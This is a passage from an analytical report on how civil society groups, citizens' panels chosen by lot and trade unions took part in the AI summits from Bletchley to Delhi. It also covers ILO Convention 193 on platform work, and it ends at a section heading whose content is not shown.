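The day before the Delhi summit opened, Apar Gupta, founder director of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, published *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), which analysed who was running the summit's events. Gupta counted 793 public events. Central and state government bodies were involved in organising about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35%. If the two groups do not overlap, that leaves about 198 events for everyone else, including universities, think tanks, foreign organisations and civil society.

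Gupta also did what he called a "rough keyword analysis" of the programme. He found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. Company executives had their own roundtable and joined a plenary with leaders, but workers' leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable.

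The percentages are useful as a rough guide, but they have several weaknesses:

- Gupta does not explain how he classified an event with several organisers. A session that a ministry, a company and a university ran together could belong in any of three groups.
- Every event counts the same, whether it was a plenary with heads of state or a panel in a small room.
- The organiser is a poor guide to who spoke. A state IT department can invite its critics, and a charity can fill a panel with its sponsors.
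- A title may not reveal the content. A session called "Trusted AI at Scale" could be entirely about discrimination.
- The analysis covers the programme as it stood before the summit, and there are no matching figures for London, Seoul or Paris.

It is also unclear whether the 793 events include side events. Gupta writes about the summit's own programme, but Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, describes the foundation's analysis as covering side events too. If they were included, civil society's share of the official programme was probably smaller than its share of the total, because rights groups were more likely to organise events outside the venue.

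Even with these doubts, the main finding is probably right, because the gap between three-quarters and one-quarter is too large for a few dozen doubtful cases to reverse. It also fits with Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), which described strong engagement with civil society on rights as "woefully absent from the start".

Some people in India thought the summit's breadth was its achievement. M. K. Dutta, who directs an AI centre at Amity, a private Indian university, argued in The Federal's *Will AI summit deliver outcomes benefiting Global South?* (2026) that bringing everyone together was "in itself a major impact". He expected people with ideas but no money to meet investors there. That may have been true for a student or a small company, but it has little bearing on whether a rights group could influence a government.

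### The Global Network Initiative's two days in Delhi

The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi ran the largest civil society programme around the Delhi summit. It addressed two problems that outside groups had complained about for years, lack of money and late notice. The organisers helped 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global Majority, to attend. They also held seven events beforehand, starting in Oslo in June 2025, then in Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi, Barcelona (twice) and Geneva. The Indian government accredited four of the seven. The Oslo meeting took place before the period the government's call covered.

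The Delhi programme began on 16 February, when close to 300 academics, campaigners, funders and technical experts met without governments or companies to share research and prepare for the week. A larger public meeting on 17 February, the Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance, was an official satellite event of the summit. It drew more than 400 people from over 55 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative. The organisers' breakdown of attendees by type of organisation covers 360 people.

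| Participants on 17 February | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society and think tanks | 153 | 43% |
| Foundations | 55 | 15% |
| Government | 46 | 13% |
| Companies and industry associations | 42 | 12% |
| Academia | 36 | 10% |
| International and standards organisations | 10 | 3% |
| Press and others | 18 | 5% |

The most important number in the breakdown is the 46 people from government, because without them the other participants would mostly have been talking to each other. The breakdown does not show which governments they came from or whether any of them had worked on the declaration. About 60% of participants came from Asia, Africa or Latin America, and about a third from Europe or North America, a much wider mix than on the Bletchley guest list.

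The sponsors of the 17 February meeting included Google, Amazon, Airbnb, Mozilla, the MacArthur Foundation and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* lists a session on how outside groups could move from being consulted to setting agendas and making decisions. Its speakers included representatives of two sponsors, the president of the MacArthur Foundation and a policy director from Amazon. The Global Network Initiative has technology companies among its members and sees their presence as part of the purpose. Still, a company with access to the leaders' day was helping to pay for a discussion of why others lacked it.

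The organisers say their contacts with the Indian government made the summit more open, including by winning official recognition for their own events. This is plausible, but the recognition did not get civil society into the venue on the leaders' day, 19 February. Access Now, an international digital rights group, listed a fireside chat and a reception for that evening, after the leaders had given their speeches.

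### A growing home, or a substitute for admission

Alanoca and Okolo see value in the side events. They argue that as the official summits have narrowed, events outside the main programme have become "more formalized spaces" for people who work on AI ethics and safety. They cite the participatory AI symposium, the 17 February convening, a research colloquium for the Global South and AI Safety Connect. Four events are weak evidence of a trend, and everything around the Delhi summit was bigger than before. But the symposium had already been part of the Paris week, and the Global Network Initiative planned further work with the Swiss before Geneva. People who meet regularly can keep their contacts and arguments from one host to the next, which matters because the summit series has no secretariat.

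Even on this hopeful view, holding a separate event for each community has a drawback, because people concerned with catastrophic risk can spend the week at one and people concerned with discrimination at another. At Bletchley, the host put both groups in the same roundtables with ministers and companies. The Deccan Herald opinion article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* concedes that Bletchley was exclusive but argues that it came closest to bringing AI's advocates "face-to-face with their critics".

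The less charitable reading is that hosts tolerate or encourage side events because they keep critics busy elsewhere. The record of closed sessions gives this some support. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* notes that the second day of the summits has consistently been for private talks between governments and industry, with very few seats for civil society. Hosts have pointed to other events when challenged, as Donelan did in the Commons after Bletchley.

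The four summits give no sign that fewer side events would have meant more places at the official meetings, though four summits with four different hosts cannot settle the matter. Seoul had no independent programme to compare with London's or Delhi's, yet it admitted far fewer academic and civil society bodies than Bletchley did. The order of events in London also suggests that side events were not replacing admission, since Coldicutt set up her forum only after the attempt to open the summit had failed.

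More likely, the hosts would have closed their leaders' sessions anyway, and a lively fringe made this less embarrassing. An outside group would therefore achieve little by boycotting the side events. The risk is that it accepts them as a fair exchange for access to the leaders' sessions. Hickok and colleagues, who organised the biggest side event in Delhi, don't accept that exchange. They write that the terms of inclusion there "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and a host can withdraw what it has granted, as India did on the leaders' day.

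They propose "mingled tracks" for future summits, in which governments, companies and civil society would deliberate together instead of holding parallel programmes. Switzerland could try this without opening the leaders' session. It could send the officials drafting the Geneva declaration to a few working meetings with outside groups in spring 2027, while the text can still be changed.

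## The People's Panel on AI and other citizens' panels

In the week of the Bletchley summit, Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI at the AI Fringe. It recruited a dozen members of the public by lot, gave them four days to learn about AI and follow the debate, and asked them for recommendations. Most other outsiders who reached a summit or a side event had volunteered, or had been invited because of their work.

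### Selection by lot and deliberation

Courts choose juries by lot, a method also called sortition. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on data governance, explains that organisers of a citizens' panel usually invite a large number of people and then hold a lottery among those who agree to take part. They normally adjust the lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and similar characteristics. The Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) notes that many lotteries can meet the same targets, and that each spreads the chance of selection differently among the volunteers.

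The members then deliberate by hearing evidence, questioning experts and discussing the issue before reaching conclusions. Panels range from about 15 people who meet for a day or two to about 100 who meet for some 20 days. According to research cited in *From Clicks to Consensus*, such groups discuss issues well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate. But *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) warns that citizens' juries of 12 to 24 people are prone to groupthink and may reflect the range of public opinion poorly.

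The online vote before the Paris summit, unlike a panel, was open to anyone, and nobody had to hear an argument before voting. A panel is better for questions that involve trade-offs, because its members have time to change their minds.

### Twelve recruits, eleven finishers

The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme, both at Cambridge University, also contributed money. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research firm, ran the discussions. The project took six weeks from design to delivery, according to Connected by Data (2024). Henrietta Hopkins, the firm's director, had feared that this was too fast for proper deliberation, but said afterwards that she had kept to its principles.

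The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in this kind of selection, sent details to a list of people who had opted in to hear about such projects. More than 490 expressed an interest, and the foundation drew 12 of them, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* by Tim Davies (2023), Connected by Data's research and practice director. The 12 were evenly split by gender, aged between 22 and 70, and broadly matched the ethnic mix of the UK. Some felt confident explaining AI and others were completely new to it. They included a civil servant, a carer and a tearoom owner, according to *Let's give people power over AI* by Tennison and Davies.

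Accounts differ on whether the panel had 12 members or 11. All 12 met on Zoom on 25 October 2023, but the organisers thanked only 11 people by name in their bulletin of 3 November, and the AI Fringe report lists the same 11. One person must have dropped out in between. The members all came from England, although the Kavli Centre (KCESP) says they came from across the UK.

### Four days in London

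The members travelled to London on Tuesday 31 October and began with kinds of AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. Afterwards they went to the British Library to hear speakers including Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta.

The UK government's summary of its pre-summit events, published the same day, reported concerns that public scepticism and fear were holding back the use of AI. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023) pointed out that few, if any, of those events had included direct discussions with the public. The panel's discussions suggested that learning about particular technologies would make people trust some of them more and others less, which a publicity campaign is unlikely to achieve.

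On the Wednesday the members tried out ChatGPT, which named Boris Johnson as prime minister more than a year after he had left office. Many of them were surprised to learn that the model's training data stopped at a certain date. They also had 15-minute one-to-one conversations with Cambridge scientists. At a Fringe session on public voice, they asked whether the debate should start from what is good for society instead of from the technology, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023).

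The panel did not attend the summit, but on the Thursday its members watched a recording of the previous day's closing session at Bletchley, in which the working groups reported their conclusions. They then questioned four experts, including Katie Arthur, who worked for the government department running the summit, and Martin Tisné, who later led the contact group on public interest AI before the Paris summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) also reports that Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, an expert invited to the summit, had raised the idea there of using selection by lot to bring citizens into AI advisory bodies. The panel's members, who were in London during the summit, had been selected by lot themselves.

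The members spent Friday morning writing recommendations and presented them at 13:30 in Friends House, a Quaker building in Euston. People from Google, Mozilla, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute responded. By then the summit was over, and its declaration had been public for two days.

### The panel's recommendations and its view of the summit

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the seven recommendations in full. In short, the panel wanted:

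1. a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the Global South in regulation
2. a British system of governance in which experts, companies and civil society supply evidence, and the government and citizens work on the decisions
3. more awareness of AI's risks and opportunities, from the classroom to the workplace
4. a safe transition to working alongside AI, perhaps with a retraining fund that employers pay into
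5. a continuing national conversation about AI that keeps the panel going
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something goes wrong

The global body is the most ambitious of these recommendations. If its citizen members had a vote, they would reach the highest of the five degrees of participation, deciding, which no summit has offered to anyone outside government. The retraining fund and the flight recorder are specific enough for a ministry to estimate their cost. The sixth recommendation is so general that any government could agree with it without changing anything.

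Four of the seven recommendations ask for more public involvement, which Connected by Data also campaigns for. The organisers had asked the members to consider how the public might be involved in decisions about AI, which steered them towards that answer. Members may also have reached it on their own, since people who have just enjoyed taking part are likely to recommend it.

In its verdict on the summit and the Fringe, the panel shared concerns with both sides of the argument about catastrophic risk and present harms. Members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of AI safety, and that speakers had compared it with safety in nuclear power and aviation. They had wanted to hear more about practical ways to stop AI becoming a weapon of mass destruction, and about climate change, harm already occurring through social media, and the power of technologists. In their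 discussions they called for binding laws with penalties, and asked why Britain was not following the European Union in this.

### The evaluation and the panel's effects

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had a seat on the panel's advisory group, paid for an independent evaluation. The evaluator followed the panel during the week, ran an anonymous survey of people who had watched its work, and acted partly as an adviser by helping the organisers adjust as they went. On the Thursday, before the panel had agreed any recommendations, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the energy and flexibility of those involved.

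According to Tennison and Davies, most panel members arrived afraid of AI and became more hopeful as they learned what it could not do. One said on the second day that they were still on the fence but now had "different hopes and concerns". Another, Janet Wiegold, recalled members waking at three in the morning to write down questions. Several called the experience life-changing. The group kept meeting monthly on Zoom, which the organisers had not planned, and two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit that December.

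The panel also impressed people who heard it. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the panel that its presentation was the most important event of his week. Another listener said it was humbling to realise how lost in detail experts get. These reactions are probably sincere, but the organisers collected them from an audience that had chosen to come.

There is no sign that the panel changed policy. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), which covers the following three months, lists talks, a policy briefing and meetings about AI in schools, but no decision by a government or company. In March 2024, Connected by Data still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously as one of the challenges ahead. The briefing recommended that the organisers of future summits run a similar panel alongside each one, and that sponsors set aside money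 for it.

### Later summits and a Swiss assembly

None of the next three hosts, Seoul, Paris and Delhi, seems to have taken up that request and held a panel chosen by lot. In Paris and Delhi, the public took part mainly by responding online. The participatory AI symposium held alongside both of those summits was not a citizens' panel.

Citizens' panels were spreading outside the summits. Belgium organised one on AI when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024. The panel's report, *Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'Union européenne*, has nine key messages. The first is that AI should help people at work without replacing them.

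The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss technical university, held a larger assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The assembly discussed AI in Switzerland and had no formal link to the Geneva summit, but it would be an obvious model for a summit panel. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail how participants were selected.

| | People's Panel, 2023 | Swiss assembly, 2025 |
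|---|---|---|
| Who received an invitation | People on an opt-in list | 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland |
| Volunteers | Over 490 | 177 |
| Members | 12, of whom 11 finished | 40 |
| Length | Four days in one week, after a two-hour online meeting | Four days over two weekends |
| Result | 7 recommendations | 20 proposals |

The Swiss method is better because it starts from the whole population rather than people who have already signed up to hear about panels. Still, only about 2.5% of those who received the letter volunteered. Of those who answered the accompanying survey, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered but only 7% of the volunteers. The organisers weighted the final draw to correct for such gaps, which lowered the university-educated share to 37.5% but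 raised the right's share only to 8%.

The Swiss participants proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit it, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had organised the assembly, and one of its professors gave the opening lecture. In the exit survey, participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. EPFL may well have been scrupulous, but participants could judge only the speakers they heard, and a critic of public spending on AI research might have led them to different proposals.

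### What a dozen people can represent

A panel of 12 is too small to reflect a country's opinions. If 10% of a population holds a view, a random draw of 12 people has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it. With 40 people, the chance falls to 1.5%. Balancing the panel by age or ethnicity helps only if opinions differ by age or ethnicity, and a single member may have to represent a whole region or generation. The AI Fringe report acknowledges that no one group can speak for the entire public and that members did not agree on everything.

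The problem is greater at an international meeting. The panel had nobody from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, let alone from the other 27 countries represented at Bletchley. It recommended including the Global South, but had no members living there who could say what good inclusion would look like. The members also had no mandate. Unlike union leaders or ministers, they could not be removed or held to what they had said.

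Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues that citizens across the world have many of the same hopes and fears about AI once they have had time to discuss it. The English and Swiss panels both wanted education about AI from childhood, money for retraining, and limits on decisions by machines. But these panels came from two rich European countries, and people living beside a new data centre in a poorer country may have other priorities.

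Even if they aren't a representative sample, a dozen residents can show a summit what people without a professional stake conclude after hearing the arguments, and ask questions that specialists have stopped asking. They can also test a host's claims about what the public thinks, as the People's Panel did on its first day. For this to be useful, officials have to listen before the summit's text is final.

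### The proposed Citizens' Track for Geneva

Campaigners now want to link many panels instead of relying on one. In March 2026, Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, held an online workshop with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. More than 50 people discussed a "Citizens' Track" for the UN's dialogue on AI and the Geneva summit, modelled on one launched at the UN climate conference in 2025, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Some participants objected to the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others feared that without careful design, the track would reach only people who had the time, money and interest to take part.

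The organisers and their partners published a white paper on 6 July, as the UN dialogue opened. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, its main proposal is for "docking points", places in the official process where leaders would commit to hearing and considering the results of public deliberations around the world. This would deal with the People's Panel's biggest weakness, that nobody at the summit had agreed to receive its recommendations. It would also make the choice of country less important, because panels in Lagos and Lyon could both report. But leaders would not have to reply to the results, only consider them. Somebody would also have to reduce dozens of reports to a few pages that ministers might read, which would give that person a good deal of power over what the public appeared to want.

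Switzerland has not adopted the idea. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications promised events and consultations on the "Road to Geneva" for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, but its August announcement did not include a citizens' panel. Organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website, so campaigners could list a panel there. They would need to start recruiting members by early spring to present the panel's conclusions before the summit opens on 21 June 2027.

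## Trade unions and workers' demands

Unions had long bargained over new technology when the summits began. None appeared on the guest lists at Bletchley or Seoul, two union leaders spoke in Paris, and unions had little visible presence in Delhi. Meanwhile, they sought a treaty at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, where workers' delegates vote, and got one in June 2026.

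### What unions have asked for

Most of the demands come from four international bodies. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) brings together national federations such as Britain's TUC, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) does the same in Europe. UNI Global Union represents service workers, such as cashiers and cleaners, and IndustriALL represents workers in manufacturing, mining and energy.

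Scoop's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports the ITUC's demands at the Paris summit. The ETUC made its demands in a letter to President Macron, which Pascale Davies reported for Euronews in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*. Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, gave a longer list in an interview with Eco-Business, *Q&A*. IndustriALL's position appears in its account of a union meeting, *How unions are shaping the future of work*.

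| Demand | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| A say before an employer introduces AI | ITUC, UNI, IndustriALL |
| Collective bargaining over AI | ITUC, UNI, IndustriALL |
| Rules on automated management and surveillance | ITUC; ETUC (rules on AI at work in general) |
| Human oversight of decisions on jobs, pay and conditions | ITUC |
| Better pay and conditions for data-labelling workers | UNI |
| A shorter working week, and taxes on companies that develop or use AI | UNI |
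| Stronger competition law, including breaking up Big Tech | ETUC |
| Better union representation at AI summits | ETUC |

An employer that consults a union has to listen but can then go ahead anyway, while collective bargaining ends in an agreement that both sides have accepted. Hoffman wants bargaining on everything to do with technology. She points to Germany, where elected works councils have an explicit mandate to bargain over technology, and says that new systems work better there when workers support them. Jacob Plat of the Dutch federation FNV told the IndustriALL meeting that digitalisation should be negotiated, not imposed. Unions have much less left to negotiate once a company has bought a system and reorganised its staff around it.

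Automated management, also called algorithmic management, means using software to assign tasks, set targets, and rate or discipline workers. At the same meeting, Idawati Binti Idrus, from Malaysia, described employers using turnstile data to find workers' mistakes and printing the records for personnel investigations, which can affect pay and bonuses.

The ITUC insists that algorithms must not replace human "oversight" of employment and wages. This is a weaker demand than requiring a human to make each decision, since a manager who approves 200 software recommendations in a morning is arguably overseeing them.

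The demand about data labelling concerns people who help to make AI: data labellers, who tag images and text so that models can learn from them, and content moderators, who filter out violent or abusive material. Hoffman calls them a hidden workforce, mostly in the Global South and very badly paid. They rarely work directly for the company whose model they help to train, so a union that bargains only with their immediate employer may be negotiating with a subcontractor that can't raise wages much.

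### From no invitation to a panel in Paris

The ETUC, UNI and the American federation AFL-CIO had no place at Bletchley, and signed the protest letter that the TUC helped to coordinate. France, by contrast, gave workers' representatives seats in its contact group on work. The group's leader, Sana de Courcelles, moderated a panel on the main stage on 10 February 2025. UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Hoffman as a speaker alongside the chief executives of Airbus and the recruitment company Adecco, and the ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo. Hoffman said workers were right to fear for their futures, but that an inclusive transition was possible if unions could bargain over it.

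Eric Manzi, the ITUC's deputy general secretary, also spoke at the summit. He called for stronger national and international regulation, and accepted that digitalisation and AI were inevitable. For him, the issue was who manages the change. According to the European Economic and Social Committee, its president, Oliver Röpke, spoke at a high-level roundtable on AI in the workplace. The committee is an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, and its workers' group had nominated Röpke.

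UNI also helped to bring in Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator. She represented African Tech Workers Rising, a UNI-backed project that organises workers in the data supply chain. The project was a featured presenter at the summit. Few other outsiders at any of the summits could describe harm they had experienced at work.

Hoffman and Manzi spoke, which is the second of the five degrees and one below that of the contact group's worker members. UNI described Hoffman as one of the few participants who spoke directly for workers, and the ETUC evidently thought there should have been more of them.

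### The letter to Macron and the counter-summit

The ETUC, which represents 45 million workers, argued in its letter, sent on the day of Hoffman's panel, that any effort to make AI good for workers would fail if a handful of technology companies monopolised it. This goes beyond the usual union case. If a few suppliers control the technology, most of the money could go to them even when an employer and a union agree on how to share the gains from AI.

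The letter came too late to affect the Paris statement, just as the TUC's letter had come too late before Bletchley. Its request for better representation at future summits was better timed, since India had not yet begun its preparations. But the letter went to Macron and the EU institutions, who would not choose the participants for the Delhi summit.

Other unionists spent that Monday at a "counter-summit" in the Théâtre de la Concorde, less than a kilometre from the official venue. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports their argument that AI was already destroying jobs and making the remaining ones worse. Macron, meanwhile, was calling for France and Europe to catch up on AI investment.

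Several trade unionists described AI systems used in their workplaces. Sandrine Larizza, of the CGT union at the public employment agency France Travail, said that AI now answered unemployed people's emails with job offers, often for low-paid subcontracted work. She complained of fewer staff, faster work and "an industrialization of our professions". France Travail had announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral a few days earlier. Marie Vairon, who leads the Sud PTT union at the postal group La Poste, said that managers were testing around 40 AI projects with postal workers. La Poste had used one tool across the group since 2023 for schedules and simpler tasks, with results she called inconclusive. Its bank had a chatbot, Lucy, that handled about 300,000 calls a month.

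These accounts come from opponents and don't show how many jobs AI had removed, but they are specific enough to check, unlike most of the official speeches about AI and work. They also contradict the idea that better bargaining is enough, since Larizza objected to what automation was doing to a public service as well as to how managers had introduced it.

Not everyone at the theatre rejected AI. Stéphanie de Vanssay, an adviser on digital education at the teachers' union UNSA, took a position close to Manzi's. She said that students were using AI "whether we like it or not" and that schools urgently needed to explain how and why.

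### The pledge that 70 employers signed

The Paris summit's main product for workers was a voluntary promise by companies, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). It has six objectives:

- dialogue with workers' representatives when companies adopt, use and assess AI, "including through collective bargaining"
- investment in skills, with retraining in collaboration with unions
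- safety, health, autonomy and dignity at work
- non-discrimination, including in recruitment
- privacy, with protection from the misuse of digital surveillance
- fair sharing of AI's benefits among companies and along supply chains

Companies mostly promise to "promote", "foster", "support" and "encourage", and a company could do all of these and still install a system that its union opposes. The clause on recruitment promises too much, because it commits companies to ensuring that AI eliminates bias, which nobody knows how to guarantee. No clause reserves decisions on hiring, pay or dismissal for a human.

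The strongest clause covers data-labelling workers. Signatories undertake to require their AI suppliers to respect global standards for these workers, including living wages, healthy and safe workplaces and fundamental labour rights. This could have some effect, because a large customer can put such a condition in a contract. It also puts pressure on the company at the top of the supply chain, which addresses the problem of subcontractors who cannot afford to pay more.

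The document has no named author. The ministry's file name ends in "Final310125", which suggests somebody finished the text on 31 January, 11 days before governments adopted the summit's declaration. But the pledge quotes that declaration, in wording that differs from the published version. Whoever wrote the pledge probably worked from a draft, and so was in the French organising team or close to it.

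Outside groups evidently contributed to the pledge. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and civil society groups, says its guidelines on data labelling informed it. The non-profit's head sat on the summit's steering committee. The pledge also cites a joint statement on sharing productivity gains with workers by the G7's official union and business groups. Unions may well have asked for the bargaining clause, since it matches what they had long wanted, but there is no public draft to show when it was added.

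More than 70 employers signed the pledge, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The announcement does not name them, and the ministry's copy has only a bracketed note where the first signatories' logos should go. Readers therefore cannot tell from either document whether their own employer signed or whether the largest AI developers did. Whether those developers signed matters most for the supply-chain clause, because they buy much of the world's data labelling.

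Hoffman welcomed the pledge but called it "not a replacement for regulation". The arrangements for checking it support her view. Companies were to monitor their own progress. An international working group, whose members the pledge does not specify, would propose a short list of indicators by September 2025, and companies' initial self-assessments "can be" combined into a collective result for the G7 summit in France in 2026. Both dates have passed, and it is unclear whether either step took place. A combined result would also hide which companies had done nothing. The pledge provides for no complaints from workers and no penalties, and its support for "audits and certifications" does not commit employers to letting outsiders audit whether they keep their promises.

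After the Delhi summit, the ILO held a one-hour webinar, *AI and the World of Work*, to build on the steps taken since Paris. The speakers were Anousheh Karvar, a French government delegate, and Evelyn Astor, the ITUC's director of economic and social policy. The event kept a union involved in discussions between summits, but a webinar cannot verify what 70 companies did.

### Delhi: sessions about workers

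The Delhi summit had several sessions on work, but none of the speakers named in the most accessible accounts is a trade unionist. A unionist may well have spoken at one of the smaller events, since the programme had hundreds. Still, unions had nothing in Delhi as visible as Hoffman's place on the main stage in Paris.

On the opening day, a panel on the future of work argued that AI could improve job matching and training if governments planned for it. Panellists also proposed compulsory impact assessments, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Kicks Off* (2026). S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the ministry running the summit, told attendees that AI was unlikely to seriously harm employment, according to Deccan Herald's *Policymakers and industry leaders urge employees to focus on reskilling* (2026).

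The discussion on the second day was more worried. New Kerala's *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said countries needed strong social protection as well as retraining. The Indian government's own account of the session, NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026), mentions early signs of pressure on younger workers in the jobs that AI affects most. These signs fit poorly with Krishnan's reassurance a day earlier.

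Non-profit organisations partly filled the gap. Aapti Institute's *Policy Roundtable* shows that the Indian research group ran a roundtable on the future of work with the Robert Bosch Foundation and Jan Sahas, which supports migrant workers. Such groups often know informal workers better than the big unions do, but the workers don't elect them.

India also produced an "Equitable AI Transition Playbook", a guide for governments on protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI. The Central Bureau of Communication's *Mann ki Baat* (2026), a government publication, says India developed it in partnership with the ILO. Unions help govern the ILO, but its staff can write a guide without a vote by workers' delegates, so the partnership does not show that unions approved the text.

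Four days before the summit opened, Indian unions held a nationwide strike against new labour codes, which they said undermined collective bargaining and the right to form unions. *Beyond the glitter of the AI summit* (2026), an opinion article in Scroll by Nandita Haksar, who has written a book about car workers and robots, connects the strike to the summit. Haksar argues that the summit's speakers told workers to improve their skills and ignored what technology was doing to the working class as a whole. She undercounts the sessions on employability, reporting only one, but the official discussions do seem to have centred on skills.

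The demands closest to AI came from delivery workers and drivers who get their work through apps. They went on strike in late December 2025, less than two months before the summit. Progressive International's *India's gig workers strike for dignity and protection* (2025) lists their demands, including work allocation "without algorithmic discrimination", no penalties without due process, and recognition of their right to bargain. Some groups also struck on New Year's Eve. They wanted a guaranteed monthly income of between 24,000 and 40,000 rupees, transparent pay, and an end to arbitrary account suspensions, according to DW. The workers addressed these demands to the platforms and to India's central and state governments, not to the summit.

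In March, a month after the summit, IndustriALL's Indian affiliates met in New Delhi and complained of workers' "systematic exclusion" from decision-making. IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026) reports this as a general complaint about industrial and technological change, with the summit as one example among many.

Indian unions do not all take the same position, however. In June, B. Surendran of the Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh, which calls itself India's largest union centre, spoke about AI at the ILO's annual conference in Geneva. According to Organiser, he praised India's record on social security and called for responsible technological change and respect for workers' dignity. His message was much friendlier than that of the February strikers. But the ILO's rules allowed him to speak there without an invitation from an AI summit host.

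### How workers vote at the ILO

The ILO is tripartite, meaning governments, employers and workers run it together. Each of its 187 member states can send four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate has one vote (IndustriALL, 2018). A government nominates the worker delegate in agreement with the country's most representative unions. Worker delegates can vote as they like, even against their own government, according to *Annual Conference International Labour Organisation Geneva* by the Irish union federation ICTU.

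Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, the conference examines delegates' credentials and can refuse to admit someone by a two-thirds vote. This is a safeguard against governments that send compliant delegates.

The conference also needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention, the ILO's name for a treaty. If every country sent a full delegation, workers would hold 187 of the 748 votes, or 25%, which is too few to block a convention on their own. But governments would hold only 50%, so they could not adopt a convention if workers and employers united against it, whereas at an AI summit governments can adopt a text despite such opposition.

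Workers as a group therefore reach the highest degree of participation, deciding, although they share the decision with two other groups. Other civil society groups, such as digital rights groups and charities for migrants, have no vote. A new union of delivery riders has no vote either unless it gets the national delegate's seat, which, according to IndustriALL, invariably goes to someone from a national union centre. The centre can bring riders as advisers, but advisers cannot vote, and they can speak only if their delegate asks and the conference president agrees. The ILO has settled who represents workers by choosing the biggest established unions, which is clear but not always fair.

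### Negotiating Convention 193

In Paris, the ITUC had called for a binding ILO convention on platform work, work that people get through apps and websites, such as driving, delivery, cleaning or labelling data. The ILO's Governing Body, where workers hold a quarter of the seats, had already put the subject on the agenda in 2023. Negotiators met at the conferences of June 2025 and June 2026, so the convention would probably have gone ahead whatever happened in Paris.

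The unions came to the talks with a model treaty, which the ITUC had asked Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer at York University in Toronto, to write. De Stefano (2025) published it as *ILO Platform Workers Convention* and also advised the workers' side during the talks. Unions are not known to have put forward a complete draft at any of the AI summits.

Employers and a few governments wanted more flexible rules, while workers and most governments wanted stronger ones, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Non-profit groups tried to influence the wording from outside. Human Rights Watch submitted comments throughout, and Privacy International's *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* argued that the draft did not deal properly with automated systems.

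In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) explains that the spokespersons for employers and workers settled several of the hardest articles behind closed doors, with the committee's chair present. These included the articles on responsible use of automated systems, on explanation and review of automated decisions, and on closing workers' accounts. Governments had fewer chances to put their views on record. At the AI summits, by contrast, governments usually negotiated in private while unions waited for the result.

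The conference adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and the United Kingdom was among those that abstained. The figures count delegates, and each government has two votes, so the American and New Zealand governments alone could account for four of the eight votes against. *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, by Littler, an American law firm that represents employers, mistakenly refers to eight countries voting no.

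Negotiators ran out of time to finish the recommendation meant to accompany the convention. It would not have been binding, but it would have given governments detailed guidance, which some of the convention's phrases badly need.

### What the Convention requires of automated management

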